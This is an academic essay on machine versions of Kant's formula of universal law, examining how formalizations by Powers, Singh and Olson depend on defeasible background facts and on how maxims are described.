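# Defeasible Reasoning and Background Knowledge in Machine Versions of Kant's Universal Law Test

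## The universalization test and three ways to mechanize it

The formula of universal law is a test for principles of action that Immanuel Kant published in 1785. A person may act on a principle only if he or she can at the same time will "that it should become a universal law" (quoted in Olson 2026, *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*). Kant presented the formula as one wording of the categorical imperative, his name for the supreme principle of morality. Another wording, the formula of humanity, requires people to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means.

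Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to build computer systems able to reason about right and wrong, have been trying since at least 2005 to turn the formula of universal law into a program. The formula appeals to them because it is a procedure rather than a list of rules. A programmer working from a list has to write down "do not harm", "do not lie" and so on, and then the exceptions (surgeons cut people open), whereas Kant's formula mentions no particular action. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh 2022) chooses Kant's theory as the most natural to automate, without arguing that it is the best one. But because the formula contains so little, somebody has to supply facts about how trust and promising work before a program can find anything wrong with a lie, and most such facts have exceptions.

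### Maxims and contradictions

Kant calls the principle a person acts on a *maxim*. Olson, a computer scientist, gives a maxim two parts, an action and a purpose, as in "I will do this action for this purpose". Singh follows the philosopher Onora O'Neill in adding the circumstances, so a maxim might be "When short of cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan in order to get easy money". The purpose belongs in the maxim because the same movement can serve different ends, as when a surgeon and a murderer both cut into someone with a knife. Including the circumstances is more contentious. Olson leaves them out for now because a person who may add any circumstance can tailor a maxim until it passes the test.

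To run the test, a person imagines the maxim's universalized world, in which everyone with the maxim's purpose acts on the maxim, and checks whether he or she can will that world and the maxim together without contradiction. Whether the person would enjoy living there does not matter, which is why Olson warns against confusing the test with the Golden Rule. The test is also not a forecast, so the person need not suppose that one lie would lead everyone else to lie.

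The standard example is the lying promise. In Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, a man in need of money considers borrowing it by promising to repay it, though he knows he never will. Kant has him turn this into a law under which everyone who believes himself to be in distress promises whatever occurs to him, with no intention of keeping it. Kant concludes that such a law would make impossible both the promise and "the end one might have in making it", because nobody would believe that anyone had promised anything, and people would laugh at the words as empty pretense. This is a *contradiction in conception*, in which the universalized world cannot be coherently thought, or the action no longer serves its purpose there.

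The "or" in that definition reflects an old dispute. On the logical reading, the contradiction lies in the promise itself. If everyone in need promised falsely, the practice of promising would no longer exist, so nobody could make a false promise. On the practical reading, which the philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends, the contradiction lies between the action and its purpose. The man wills to get money by a false promise, but he also wills a world in which false promises get nobody any money. Both Olson and Singh build on the practical reading, largely because of killing. Killing does not depend on a convention, so it remains possible however many people do it, and the logical reading finds no contradiction in it. The practical reading does, because a candidate who murders a rival for a job could not hold that job securely in a world where every candidate did the same. A program that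 applies the logical reading needs a theory of what a practice consists of and when it ceases to exist, while one that applies the practical reading needs a theory of causes.

Some maxims can be universalized without contradiction and still fail. Kant describes a man who is doing well, sees others in hardship, and decides neither to help them nor to take anything from them. Kant grants that the human race could survive under such a law, and without doubt better than it does when people chatter about benevolence and also cheat one another. But the man cannot will the law, because he may someday need help from others, and his own law would leave him no hope of getting it. This is a *contradiction in the will*, in which the universalized world is conceivable but conflicts with something every rational agent must will. For Kant, a contradiction in conception reveals a strict or narrow duty, while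 a contradiction in the will reveals a wide one, which in Olson's gloss commands people to help sometimes and to some extent.

A machine may not be able to derive much of morality from the universal law test. An editorial note in the translation of the *Groundwork* argues that universalizability can, with one exception, only disqualify particular maxims and cannot yield a positive duty such as keeping promises. The exception is the duty to help others, because everyone pursues happiness and therefore wills that others assist them. The note adds that when Kant later worked out his full list of ethical duties, he derived fifteen of them from the formula of humanity. On this view, a program that runs the universal law test correctly could reject the lying promise but could not establish a duty to keep promises already made. Olson's one worked proof of a positive obligation is consistent with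 the note, since it concerns helping others.

### Conclusions that a new premise can overturn

If a program has the premises that all birds fly and that Tweety is a bird, it can deduce in classical logic that Tweety flies. If we add that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins do not fly, the program can still deduce that Tweety flies, but it can also deduce that he does not. In classical logic a contradiction entails every statement, so the program can now prove anything.

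Logic of this kind is *monotonic*: adding premises never removes a conclusion. Wright (2022), in *Rightful Machines*, a chapter on Kantian law for autonomous machines, gives the formal condition. If K′ ⊢ p and K′ ⊆ K, then K ⊢ p, where K and K′ are sets of premises and p is a conclusion. Most everyday reasoning, unlike mathematics, does not work like this. A person who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, but drops the conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Reasoning is *nonmonotonic*, or *defeasible*, when a new premise can lead the reasoner to withdraw a conclusion.

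Logicians have several devices for defeasible reasoning. A *default rule* applies unless there is information to the contrary, as in "birds fly, unless something indicates otherwise". Learning that Tweety is a penguin blocks the rule for Tweety but leaves it in force for sparrows. *Negation as failure*, which logic programmers write "not p", treats a statement as false because it cannot be derived. People reason this way when they see no 4:10 train on a timetable and conclude that there is none. For the birds, a programmer can write that a bird flies if "not exceptional", and the program infers that Tweety flies unless it can prove that Tweety is an exception. Ordinary negation would require a proof that Tweety is unexceptional, which is much harder to obtain. Conclusions drawn by negation as failure are only as reliable as the information is complete, so a program without any data on penguins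 would infer that they all fly.

Permissions under Kant's test are defeasible. A maxim passes when the search for a contradiction fails, so adding a fact to the program may produce a contradiction and remove the permission. Olson makes this dependence explicit and uses negation as failure as a default, but reverses the burden of proof, so that a maxim counts as impermissible if the system cannot prove it permissible. If the underlying logic is monotonic, though, adding facts cannot remove a contradiction that the program has already derived, and someone has to delete or weaken a premise. A machine with too few facts will therefore permit too much, which adding facts can correct, while a machine with overstated facts will forbid too much until someone revises them.

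### Powers's consistency, commonsense and coherency views

Thomas Powers raised these difficulties early. *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005) starts from the idea that a machine could sort prospective actions into the forbidden, the permissible and the obligatory by a simple consistency test on the maxim. Powers worries that such a test may be vacuous because it would forbid only obviously contradictory maxims.

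A program with no background knowledge will reject "I will repay this loan and not repay it" because it is a contradiction. It will not reject the universal form of the lying promise, "everyone who needs money makes a promise he does not mean to keep", because that sentence describes a bad but consistent state of affairs. Deriving a contradiction from it requires further premises, such as that a promise brings in money only if the lender believes it.

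Powers suggests that subsidiary maxims and other "buttressing" rules might strengthen the test. It matters which kind of rule the test relies on. A rule about when lenders believe people is factual, so a machine that uses it still has to work out for itself that the lying promise is wrong. A subsidiary maxim such as "I will not deceive" nearly gives the answer, and a test that needs it is mostly checking the new maxim against moral opinions the programmer has already put in. Powers also allows that inference in such a system may be nonmonotonic.

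A year later, Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered three views of how the categorical imperative works and what each would require of a computer. He calls them mere consistency, commonsense practical reasoning, and coherency. He asks the modest question of whether a machine could exhibit a "simulacrum of ethical deliberation", and remarks that a great many humans may do no better (2011 reprint in the collection *Machine Ethics*).

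On the mere consistency view, as Powers describes it, the machine makes straightforward deductions of actions from facts. To illustrate with the lying promise, suppose the program contains two strict rules (which do not come from Powers): a promise gets a loan only if the lender believes it, and lenders believe promises only if everyone keeps them. In the universalized world, people in need do not keep their promises, so lenders believe nobody, the promise gets no loan, and the maxim correctly fails. But if we add the true fact that somebody once broke a promise, the same rules entail that no promise ever gets a loan, so honest borrowing fails too. If we change "everyone keeps them" to "someone keeps them", the fault reverses, because a single honest borrower satisfies that condition however many people lie. Olson credits Powers with the underlying point that "all" and "some" cannot express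 how a concept like promising survives occasional defeats.

The commonsense view draws on nonmonotonic logic and research on commonsense reasoning. The paper's reference list includes Raymond Reiter's 1980 article on default reasoning, the founding work on default rules. In the running example, a default replaces the strict rule about lenders, so that a lender believes a promise unless there is reason to doubt it. A broken promise in another town gives no reason to doubt this borrower, so honest borrowing passes. In the universalized world every borrower in need is lying, which gives lenders the strongest reason for doubt, so the lying promise fails. The machine therefore needs the background assumption that people believe promises, and it must be able to drop that assumption when it models a world in which everyone lies. The default doesn't specify what counts as a reason for doubt or how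 many broken promises it takes, so someone has to add that information.

On the coherency view, ethical deliberation follows a logic similar to that of *belief revision*, the theory of how to keep a set of accepted sentences consistent when a new one is added. If a machine has already accepted the maxim of repaying what it borrows, the lying promise conflicts with it. The machine can reject the lying promise, or accept it and drop the older maxim, and consistency alone does not settle which. Default reasoning withdraws a conclusion and keeps all its rules, whereas belief revision removes a sentence from the accepted set. Wright, who is concerned with legal duties, thinks belief revision may be the better choice there because it makes every change to the rules explicit, while defeasible logics can keep conflicting rules and rank them by preference. The weakness of the coherency view is that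 a verdict depends on what the machine accepted earlier, so a machine that had accepted a swindler's maxims could add the lying promise and remain coherent.

A designer could combine these approaches, and a machine that keeps a store of maxims will still need facts with exceptions to test new ones. But Powers only outlined possible approaches. Bentzen and Lindner (2017), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, read him as proposing three possible routes, through deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), nonmonotonic logic and belief revision. They found no details of a formalization or a program in his work, and judged that the problem "in effect remains an open problem". They formalized the formula of humanity instead. Since then, Singh and Olson have each published a formalization of the universal law formula. Olson also mentions a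 partial one from 1976, by Moshe Kroy, that is closer to the Golden Rule.

### Facts with exceptions and duties with exceptions

Some Kantians are uneasy about defeasible rules, partly because they confuse defeasible facts with defeasible duties. "People usually keep their promises" is a defeasible fact, and a broken promise is an exception to it, just as a penguin is an exception to the rule that birds fly. "People should usually keep their promises" is a defeasible duty, which means that people sometimes need not keep them. A machine may need defeasible facts without including defeasible duties. In the lying promise example above, the only exceptions are to facts about lenders and belief, and the verdict on the lie is strict.

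In a footnote to the *Groundwork*, Kant defines a perfect duty as one that "permits no exception to the advantage of inclination". A few pages later, he describes how someone who breaks a duty thinks. The wrongdoer still wills that the rule against lying should hold for people in general, not that everybody should lie, but he makes an exception for himself, perhaps only this once. In Kant's terms, this reduces the universality of the principle to a mere general validity. For Kant, then, softening the moral law to "People should usually keep their promises" is not harmless, because it adopts the wrongdoer's way of thinking.

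The footnote excludes exceptions made for the sake of inclination, but it doesn't by itself settle whether there can be exceptions for some better reason, such as another duty. For truthfulness, Kant rejects those too. In an essay collected in *Critique of Practical Reason and Other Works on the Theory of Ethics*, he argues that lying to a murderer about where his victim is hiding is still a breach of duty, because "even the least exception" would make the laws of contract uncertain and useless. Many of his admirers find this hard to accept. Singh's program, which follows an argument of Korsgaard's, permits the lie without making the duty defeasible. The murderer is hiding his intentions, so the program tests a maxim of lying to a liar, and that maxim passes. Wide duties need no exceptions either. The duty to help others only requires helping sometimes, so someone who helps one stranger and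 walks past another has made no exception to it.

"A borrower repays, unless there is information to the contrary" and "a borrower ought to repay, unless there is information to the contrary" are default rules of the same form. The danger is that a designer who adds a defeasible logic to reason about facts can just as easily use it to write rules about obligations.

A correction can also look like an exception to a duty. Suppose a machine concludes that a woman did wrong by promising money she did not have, then learns that she was an actress speaking her lines. It withdraws the conclusion, as any nonmonotonic reasoner should. The machine had the facts wrong, because she never made a promise, and the duty itself is unchanged.

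## The facts that make a universalized maxim contradictory

A world with only two people shows that the universal form of the lying promise is consistent. Karli and Jan both need money. Karli borrows from Jan on a false promise to repay, and Jan does the same to Karli. The description stays consistent if we add that both lies worked and that Karli and Jan go on lending and lying to each other for the rest of their lives. The fact that lenders do not lend to borrowers they know to be lying rules this out.

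### Hegel's objection and Korsgaard's reply

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel objected that Kant's test needs outside premises. "A contradiction must be a contradiction with something", he wrote in 1821, as Kleingeld (2017) reports in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*. If everybody stole, there would be no property, but Hegel sees no contradiction in a world without property unless we already assume that property ought to exist. If he is right, a programmer can get a machine to output a verdict against theft only by first supplying that premise, and the test adds nothing.

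Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, answers an earlier version of the objection, which Hegel published in 1803, about a man who considers keeping a deposit that somebody has left with him. Hegel argued that a system without deposits conflicts with a system that has them, but contains no conflict of its own. Korsgaard agrees that a society without deposits is coherent, but she finds a conflict between the world the man wills and what he wills to do in it. He wills a law under which nobody would leave or accept deposits, and he also wills to use a deposit to get what he wants. Kant need not assume that deposits are good, because the man already wants them to exist so that he can use one.

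On this reply, a machine still needs two inputs besides the maxim's action: the agent's purpose and what would happen to the practice if everyone abused it. Neither is a value judgment, so Hegel's charge that the test covertly assumes values fails. But the formula of universal law does not contain the second input, which is a substantial claim about how people behave.

### Facts for the logical, teleological and practical readings

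How much background knowledge a machine needs depends on the kind of contradiction it tests for. The logical reading requires knowledge of when a practice such as promising ceases to exist, and Korsgaard finds those conditions hard to state. Promising survives when people sometimes break promises but could not survive if nobody kept any, and she does not say how much promise-breaking would end it. She thinks it is clear, though, that a practice has a standard purpose, and that when universal abuse makes it useless for that purpose, people find some other way to achieve it. So the logical reading, too, involves a causal claim about usefulness.

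Killing doesn't depend on any practice, so defenders of the logical reading also need another way to forbid it. Korsgaard adapts a case from Paul Dietrichson in which a parent kills children who cry at night more than average in order to get enough sleep. Everyone could act on this maxim. Dietrichson proposed to rule out such maxims with the contradiction in the will test, but Korsgaard objects that this test yields wide duties, and the duty not to kill a child is plainly not wide.

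The teleological reading treats nature, or human life, as a system in which instincts and types of action have purposes of their own. The purpose of promising is to create trust and make cooperation possible, and it could not do so if everyone lied. A machine would therefore need a list of such purposes and a reason why the agent has to care about them. Kant's argument against suicide, for example, assumes that self-love exists to preserve life, so a law of killing oneself out of self-love would turn the instinct against its purpose. Korsgaard replies that nothing stops the person considering suicide from willing away the instinct and its purpose together. Hegel's objection succeeds here, since there is a contradiction only for someone who already thinks the purpose worth keeping.

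On the practical reading, the test's result depends heavily on how the programmer describes the agent's purpose. If a man murders his rival for a job and his purpose is simply that the rival be dead, universal murder does not frustrate it. Korsgaard gets a contradiction by describing the purpose as securing the job, and defends this by arguing that to want something is to want to be secure in having it. That is plausible for jobs and money, but it does not help with killing out of hatred, where the killer wants only the immediate result, and she concedes that a contradiction will be hard to find there. Someone who made lying promises to discredit promising would also pass the test, because universal lying would give him what he wanted.

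Scholars dispute which reading is Kant's own. Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, argues that the logical reading is more faithful to the text than Korsgaard's, and that Korsgaard misunderstands the role teleology plays for Kant. Kleingeld offers a fourth reading, on which the contradiction lies between willing a maxim as one's own and willing it as a universal law, much as a person would contradict himself by willing both that he eat chocolate and that nobody eat chocolate. This reading is meant to avoid assumptions about values or the essential purposes of the will, but it still assumes that everyone in the universalized world knows the law, so lenders know that borrowers in need are lying. Kleingeld treats the collapse of the lying promise as an immediate consequence of this knowledge, not as a gradual loss of trust.

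### Olson's proof about the lying promise

Olson adopts the practical reading and writes down every fact his proofs use, which makes it possible to see what each one does. His Formula of the Universal Law Logic, or FULL, has expressions for doing, causing, willing and acting for a purpose. Does(x, b) means that agent x does action b, Causes(p, q) that p brings about q, and Wills(x, p) that x wills p to be true. A maxim has the form For(p, q), "I will do p in order to achieve q". In his example Karli wants to travel, has no money, and thinks of making a false promise to her friend Jan. Her maxim M is:

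For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

To universalize M, Olson replaces names with variables. The agent, and whatever else the purpose mentions, becomes "every". Whatever occurs only in the action becomes "some". Jan occurs only in the action, so the law does not require the whole world to lie to Jan. The universal law, UL(M), is:

∀x (Wills(x, HasTravelMoney(x)) → ∃y Does(x, falsePromise(y)))

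In words, everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. Olson then gives Karli three background facts, which belong to a set Γ of sentences describing her world:

- B1: somebody other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- B2: promising to repay brings a person travel money only if the person who receives the promise believes it.
- B3: a person believes a promise to repay only if nobody makes false promises to repay. In symbols, ∀y (Believes(y, promise(y)) → ∀u ∀v ¬Does(u, falsePromise(v))).

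Olson admits that B1 is a strong assumption and justifies it by saying that Karli can never be certain that nobody shares her aims. Strictly, that supports only the claim that someone may share them.

The proof also uses three rules about willing. Whoever wills something does not will its negation (R2), and whoever wills p also wills whatever p implies (R3). Acting on a maxim means taking the action to cause the purpose, so For(p, q) yields Causes(p, q) (R6). The test is to assume that Karli wills both UL(M) and M and look for a contradiction.

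1. From B1 and UL(M) it follows that somebody makes a false promise. By R3, Karli wills that somebody does.
2. By B3, if somebody makes a false promise, nobody believes promises to repay. So Karli wills that nobody believes them.
3. By B2, if nobody believes such promises, they bring nobody travel money. So Karli wills that they bring nobody travel money.
4. This includes her own false promise to Jan. She therefore wills that it not bring her the money, and by R2 she does not will that it does.
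5. But Karli also wills M, and by R6 M implies that her false promise brings her the money. By R3 she wills that it does.

Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so Olson concludes that M is impermissible. Step 4 applies B2, which uses a general term for promises, to false promises. For this to be strictly valid, B2 would have to cover every kind of promise explicitly, but B2 is easy to amend.

### One false promise is enough

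Under UL(M), everyone in need lies, but Step 1 of the proof uses only the consequence that somebody lies. Karli's own maxim already contains a lie, so the proof may not need the universal law at all. Olson does not discuss whether it does, but his rules are enough to settle the question.

We also need R5, the rule that acting on a maxim includes doing the action, so For(p, q) yields p (and also that the agent wills q). We now leave out UL(M) and B1 and assume only that Karli wills M.

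1. By R5, M implies that Karli makes a false promise to Jan.
2. By B3, it follows that Jan does not believe promises to repay.
3. By B2, it follows that Karli's false promise to Jan does not bring her travel money.
4. M therefore implies that the false promise does not cause her to have the money, and by R3 Karli wills that it does not.
5. By R6, M also implies that the false promise does cause her to have the money, and by R3 Karli wills that it does.
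6. By R2 she cannot will both.

This is the same contradiction, reached without universalization. Someone might object that R5 covers what follows when a person acts on a maxim, whereas Karli is only considering hers. But Olson's step 5 uses R6 in the same way, within what Karli wills, so anyone who rejects this use of R5 must also reject his proof.

B3 is too strong. Together with B2, it implies that if anybody ever makes a false promise to repay, no promise to repay brings anybody travel money. This makes successful lying promises impossible in the actual world as well as the imagined one, yet Kant's borrower is tempted because his lie would work. On Korsgaard's account, the test picks out actions that work only because they are exceptional, and people believe promises only if promises are "normally true". B3 has "always" where she has "normally". A machine with B3 therefore reaches the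 right verdict on the lying promise for the wrong reason, that lying promises never work.

B3 also makes the machine forbid honest borrowing if even one person has ever made a false promise to repay a loan. Suppose Karli means to repay, and we add to Γ the true fact that someone once made such a promise. By B3 nobody believes promises to repay, so by B2 Karli's honest promise will not get her the money, while by R6 her maxim implies that it will. Olson cites Powers for the observation that promising survives occasional defeats, which "all" and "some" cannot express, and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". He lists this as future work on the expressive power of FULL, but it also affects the theorem he has already proved, because B3 allows no defeats.

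The smallest repair to B3 is to exempt the promisor, so that Jan believes Karli only if nobody *other than Karli* makes false promises. The formula would need a place for the promisor, because promise(jan) specifies only the recipient. With this change, Karli's own lie no longer refutes her maxim. The proof needs UL(M) to produce another liar, and B1 to guarantee that there is someone for the law to apply to. But one real liar among the strangers would still prevent every honest borrower from being believed.

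Replacing "nobody" with "few" solves that problem. Lenders would believe promises to repay only if most such promises are sincere, which is close to Korsgaard's wording, so neither Karli's lie nor a few lies by strangers would matter. A contradiction would then require the whole universal law. UL(M) isn't quite strong enough to produce one, because it has each needy person make one false promise but allows him to make ten honest ones to other people. Constructing the imagined world would also involve deciding how trust falls as the proportion of liars rises.

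Kleingeld's assumption about knowledge suggests a different repair. The designer could replace B3 with the statement that nobody believes a promise he knows the promisor does not intend to keep. In a universalized world where everyone knows the law, Jan knows that Karli is lying, so Karli gets no money. In the actual world Jan does not know this, so the maxim by itself produces no contradiction, and a stranger's broken promise changes nothing. The new fact has hardly any exceptions, since it nearly defines believing a promise. If this is right, the standard example may not require a default rule about trust. However, FULL has no operator for knowledge, and the designer would have to defend the assumption that the universal law is public, because the lie fails only if people know the law. B2 would still have exceptions, since some people lend money to a brother they don't believe.

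### The facts about murder and refusing help

Olson's murder proof does not share the fault in B3. Karli's maxim is now to murder Jan, the other candidate for a job, in order to be hired over her and hold the job securely. The first background fact is that murdering a rival brings the murderer a secure job only if nobody murders the murderer. The second is that somebody else wills to be hired over Karli and hold the same job securely. The purpose mentions Karli, Jan and the job, so all three become "every", and the universal law is that whoever wills a secure job over a rival murders the rival. It follows that somebody murders Karli, so murdering Jan does not secure the job for her. The contradiction requires universalization, because the maxim alone implies only that Karli murders Jan, and nothing in the facts implies that anyone murders Karli. Murders of other people have no effect either,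 because the first fact concerns only the murder of the murderer. That fact is still too strict, since Karli might hold the job for thirty years before a rival murders her, but its exceptions do not include innocent job-seekers.

The third case is Karli's maxim of never helping anyone, in order to have time for leisure. Olson again uses two facts, that everyone wills leisure and that every living agent depends on help from someone else. He defends the second by pointing out that infants need feeding and sick people need doctors. FULL also includes a rule that whoever wills anything is alive. In the universalized world, nobody who wills leisure helps anyone. Since everyone wills leisure, nobody helps anyone, and so Karli is not alive. But in willing her maxim she wills that she is alive, and this conflict is the contradiction in the will.

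This proof fails if the first fact has a single exception. The universal law stops people from helping only if they will leisure, so one person with no interest in leisure would be free to help Karli, and the contradiction would disappear. The overstated fact in the lying-promise proof made the machine forbid too much, but here the duty to help depends on the overstatement. The proof's conclusion is also a little odd, because FULL defines an obligation to act for a purpose as a prohibition on omitting the action for that same purpose. Karli is therefore literally obliged to help somebody *in order to have leisure*.

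The opposite danger is that the test forbids helping. The British philosopher F. H. Bradley objected that if everyone relieved the poor, there would be no poor left to relieve, so charity would contradict itself. Korsgaard answers that the purpose of charity is to end want, and that a world without poverty has met this purpose in a better way. But FULL tests whether the causal link between action and purpose is broken. If a programmer added the facts that giving relieves people only while some are poor and that universal giving would leave nobody poor, it would follow that giving no longer causes relief, and charity would fail the test. To avoid this, the logic would have to distinguish a purpose that the universal law defeats from one that the law has already fulfilled.

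### The facts in Singh's system

Four years earlier, Singh had supplied facts of the same kind to her program in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks proofs and searches for them. Her system has no operator for causation, and she calls a maxim effective when its goal comes about if and only if the agent wills it. She also puts some of the background knowledge into definitions. She defines a lie as a maxim whose action requires knowingly uttering a falsehood and whose goal requires that someone believe it. Her definition therefore includes the link between belief and success, which Olson states as the fact B2.

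The proof against lying uses only one fact about human behavior, which Singh calls the convention of trust: if everyone utters a given false statement, nobody believes it. She describes this as uncontroversial and so widely accepted that most philosophers do not bother to justify it. It is much weaker than B3, which withdraws belief as soon as one person lies. Karli's single lie does not trigger the convention, so the contradiction depends on universalizing the maxim. However, the convention does not cover a world in which everyone but one person lies. If it replaced B3 in Olson's logic, the lying promise would pass, because no law would require people who don't need travel money to lie, and the condition that everyone lies would never be met. Singh avoids this problem because her logic treats a circumstance such as being short of cash as true or false of a whole world, not of one person,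 so everyone lies at once in her universalized world.

Her proof that joking is permissible also uses the convention of trust. A joke involves saying something false too, but it can still achieve its goal when no one believes it. The verdict depends entirely on how the programmer has defined the two acts, and whether those definitions already contain a moral judgment is a large, separate question.

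For the lie to the murderer at the door, Singh writes down three assumptions that she finds in Korsgaard's argument. The first is that the murderer will believe that the victim is away. The second is that people do not believe a statement if they think the speaker is lying. The third, which Singh calls the heaviest, is that if a maxim is universal, everyone believes that everyone else acts on it. This is close to Kleingeld's premise that the law is public. According to an annotation in the code, however, these common-sense assumptions are too weak to generate a prohibition, and the proof that the lie is permissible does not use them.

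### Missing facts permit and added facts forbid

In FULL, a maxim M is permissible given the facts Γ exactly when Γ, together with the agent's willing UL(M) and M, does not lead to a contradiction. With no facts at all, the machine permits the lying promise, murder and selfishness. If the rules used in the search are monotonic, as they are in a classical consistency test, adding facts to Γ can forbid more maxims but never permit a forbidden one. Added facts can likewise create obligations but never remove them, because FULL defines obligations as prohibitions on omission.

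A program can miss a contradiction because it stops searching too soon, just as it can because it lacks a relevant fact. No procedure can establish in every case that a set of first-order sentences is free of contradiction, so the program has to stop at some point. If it then permits the maxim, a longer search might still have found a contradiction.

Olson's negation-as-failure clause, by which a maxim counts as impermissible unless the system can prove it permissible, neither protects against missing facts nor lets the machine withdraw a prohibition. FULL counts M as provably permissible whenever no contradiction follows, so a machine with too few facts to derive a contradiction can prove M permissible, and the clause never applies. The clause applies only after the machine derives a contradiction, when the proofs need it to get from "permissibility is not provable" to "M is impermissible".

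Adding facts to Γ can make the test forbid harmless actions. Suppose Karli's maxim is to walk in a park in order to get fit. Its universal law is that everyone who wills to be fit walks in some park. If Γ includes the fact that Jan wills to be fit, swims, and never walks in parks, the universal law is false given Γ. In classical logic a false sentence implies every sentence, including its own negation. Karli wills the law and so, by R3, also wills its negation, which R2 forbids. The test therefore forbids Karli to walk in the park. The same reasoning rules out any maxim if Γ includes the fact that someone does not follow its universal law.

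The problem is that Olson applies R3 to implications that hold only because of contingent facts such as B1. Kleingeld attributes a narrower premise to Kant, that a person who wills x also wills what he or she knows to follow from it *necessarily and immediately*, and leaves open whether Kant would accept anything broader. If R3 were restricted to general laws, the test would permit Karli's walk, but the designer would have to decide which facts carry over to the imagined world. The restriction would not save the lying-promise proof, which would need B2 and B3 to count as laws, because those two are enough to refute Karli's maxim without universalization.

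Adding a fact that counts against a prohibition works no better. For example, a pawnbroker who makes every customer promise to come back for his watch, but lends whether or not he believes the promise because he has the watch, is an exception to B2. If we add him to Γ and keep B2, the facts contradict one another and every maxim becomes impermissible. Olson requires Γ to be consistent, so someone must find and rewrite B2 before the test can run again.

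If B2 were a default rule, the pawnbroker's shop would be an exception, but the rule would still apply in Jan's case. The machine could then withdraw the prohibition on lying to the pawnbroker. In the universalized world, customers would lie to him about coming back and still get their money, so this test finds no contradiction in the lie, whatever Kant would have thought of it. The verdict changes because a fact about lenders has an exception, not because the duty has one.

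This differs from the flexibility that Singh finds in dyadic deontic logic, the logic of conditional obligation her system uses. She presents this logic as an answer to Powers's concern about nonmonotonic reasoning because it allows obligations to lapse as the context changes. But the convention of trust is an ordinary premise, not an obligation, and adding premises to a proof in Isabelle never removes its conclusion.

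Default rules also have a drawback. If a machine uses only strict facts that are true, missing information can only make it too permissive, so anyone who trusts the facts can trust every prohibition. With defaults, a machine that lacks the information about the pawnbroker will forbid something that the test would allow given all the facts. Missing information can then cause errors in both directions, which makes prohibitions as provisional as permissions.

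## Moral judgment needed before the test can run

Even if a programmer stated every fact about lenders and rivals correctly, somebody would still have to choose the words of Karli's maxim before the machine received it. Olson assumes that this has already happened and calls the assumption a "sincere limitation". In his example, Karli murders Jan, her rival for a job. "Karli destroys a collection of cells" is also a true description of this act, and he says the test may permit it under that description.

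### One act under many descriptions

In the murder proof, Jan appears in both Karli's purpose and her action, so the universal law that Olson's procedure builds leads somebody to murder Karli. If her action is instead described as destroying a certain collection of cells, that collection appears only in the action. Under the resulting law, whoever wants a secure job over a rival destroys some collection of cells or other, which a person could do by slicing a cucumber. It no longer follows that anyone murders Karli, so the contradiction disappears.

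The programmer cannot restore the contradiction by adding the true facts that the cells are Jan's body and that destroying them is murder. Those facts imply that Karli's own act is a murder, but her rivals can still obey the law by slicing cucumbers.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe raised the general objection in 1958. She called the universalization procedure "useless" because an action has innumerable true descriptions and the verdict depends on which one the agent uses. Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, illustrates the problem with another of Anscombe's cases, in which a man kills a group of Nazis by poisoning their water supply. His action can be described as moving his arm, operating a pump, replenishing the water supply or poisoning the inhabitants. Everyone could move an arm without contradiction, but Vaccarino Bremner thinks the maxim of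 poisoning fails the test.

Circumstances add to the difficulty. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, whom Vaccarino Bremner cites, points out that causing someone pain is wrong, but not if the pain is a statutory punishment for an offense, unless the court convicted the person unjustly. A maxim needs a place for these details. Olson leaves circumstances out so that nobody can tailor a maxim to pass, but his own example of a surgeon relies on one, the patient's consent. He argues that the test would permit her to cut into a willing patient, because doing so still saves lives when everyone does it. The universal law includes only the action and the purpose, so it omits that consent unless the programmer writes it into the action.

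Leaving out circumstances does not prevent tailoring either, because Karli can narrow her purpose instead. Suppose she wants money to visit the cousin who moved to Reykjavik last spring. Hardly anyone else has that purpose, so few people would lie under the universal law, and her lie would pass the test if a few lies don't destroy trust. Olson's procedure makes the law general again if the programmer represents the cousin by a name, because it replaces the name with a variable, but it does not change a single predicate that contains all the details.

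### The agent's intention

The philosopher Onora O'Neill's answer, dating from *Acting on Principle* (1975), is that an agent cannot choose freely among the true descriptions of an act. A maxim is the principle the person actually acts on, so the relevant description is the one in the intention underlying the act. Karli buys a knife, rings a doorbell and destroys some cells, all to get Jan out of the competition. She has no interest in destroying any other cells. In a passage that Vaccarino Bremner quotes, O'Neill therefore holds that maxims can "be individuated only by referring to a person", at a place and a time.

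O'Neill's account rules out descriptions invented afterwards as excuses. It does not guarantee that the agent's intention includes everything that matters, and O'Neill allows that a maxim can be "inappropriate to the situation". Oedipus, whom Olson mentions, meant to kill a stranger on the road but killed his father. The account also helps a programmer less than it helps a person examining their own conscience, because a machine that receives a maxim as a line of code has no underlying intention to consult unless its designer also gives it a record of the goals and plans behind the maxim.

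Hooker and Kim state a similar idea as a formal rule in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. They write an action plan as C ⇒ A, where C lists the agent's reasons and A is the action. The plan must be maximal, meaning as general as possible while still describing the agent's reasoning. If C ⇒ A is an action plan, and C′ implies C but C does not imply C′, then C′ ⇒ A is not an action plan.

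In their example, an ambulance driver with no emergency turns on the siren because heavy traffic will make him late for an appointment with his boss. Few drivers are ever in that position, so all of them could do the same without the city cracking down, and this narrow plan passes the test. But if he would also use the siren when late to collect his children from day care, his real reason is that being on time is important. If all drivers acted on that reason, the city would start monitoring them, so the general plan fails.

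With this rule, Olson could put circumstances back into maxims with less risk of tailoring. However, the rule generalizes only the reasons, so the action "destroy a collection of cells" stays the same. It also allows narrow reasons if they are sincere. For example, a driver who really would use the siren only for his boss has a maximal plan, and it passes.

### Herman's rules of moral salience

Suppose the man at the pump knows the water is poisoned but doesn't care, because he only wants his wages. The poison is not part of his intention or his reasons. He can truthfully say that his maxim is to operate the pump to earn money, and everyone could act on that. For the poison to get into the maxim, something other than the test or his intention has to make him see that it matters.

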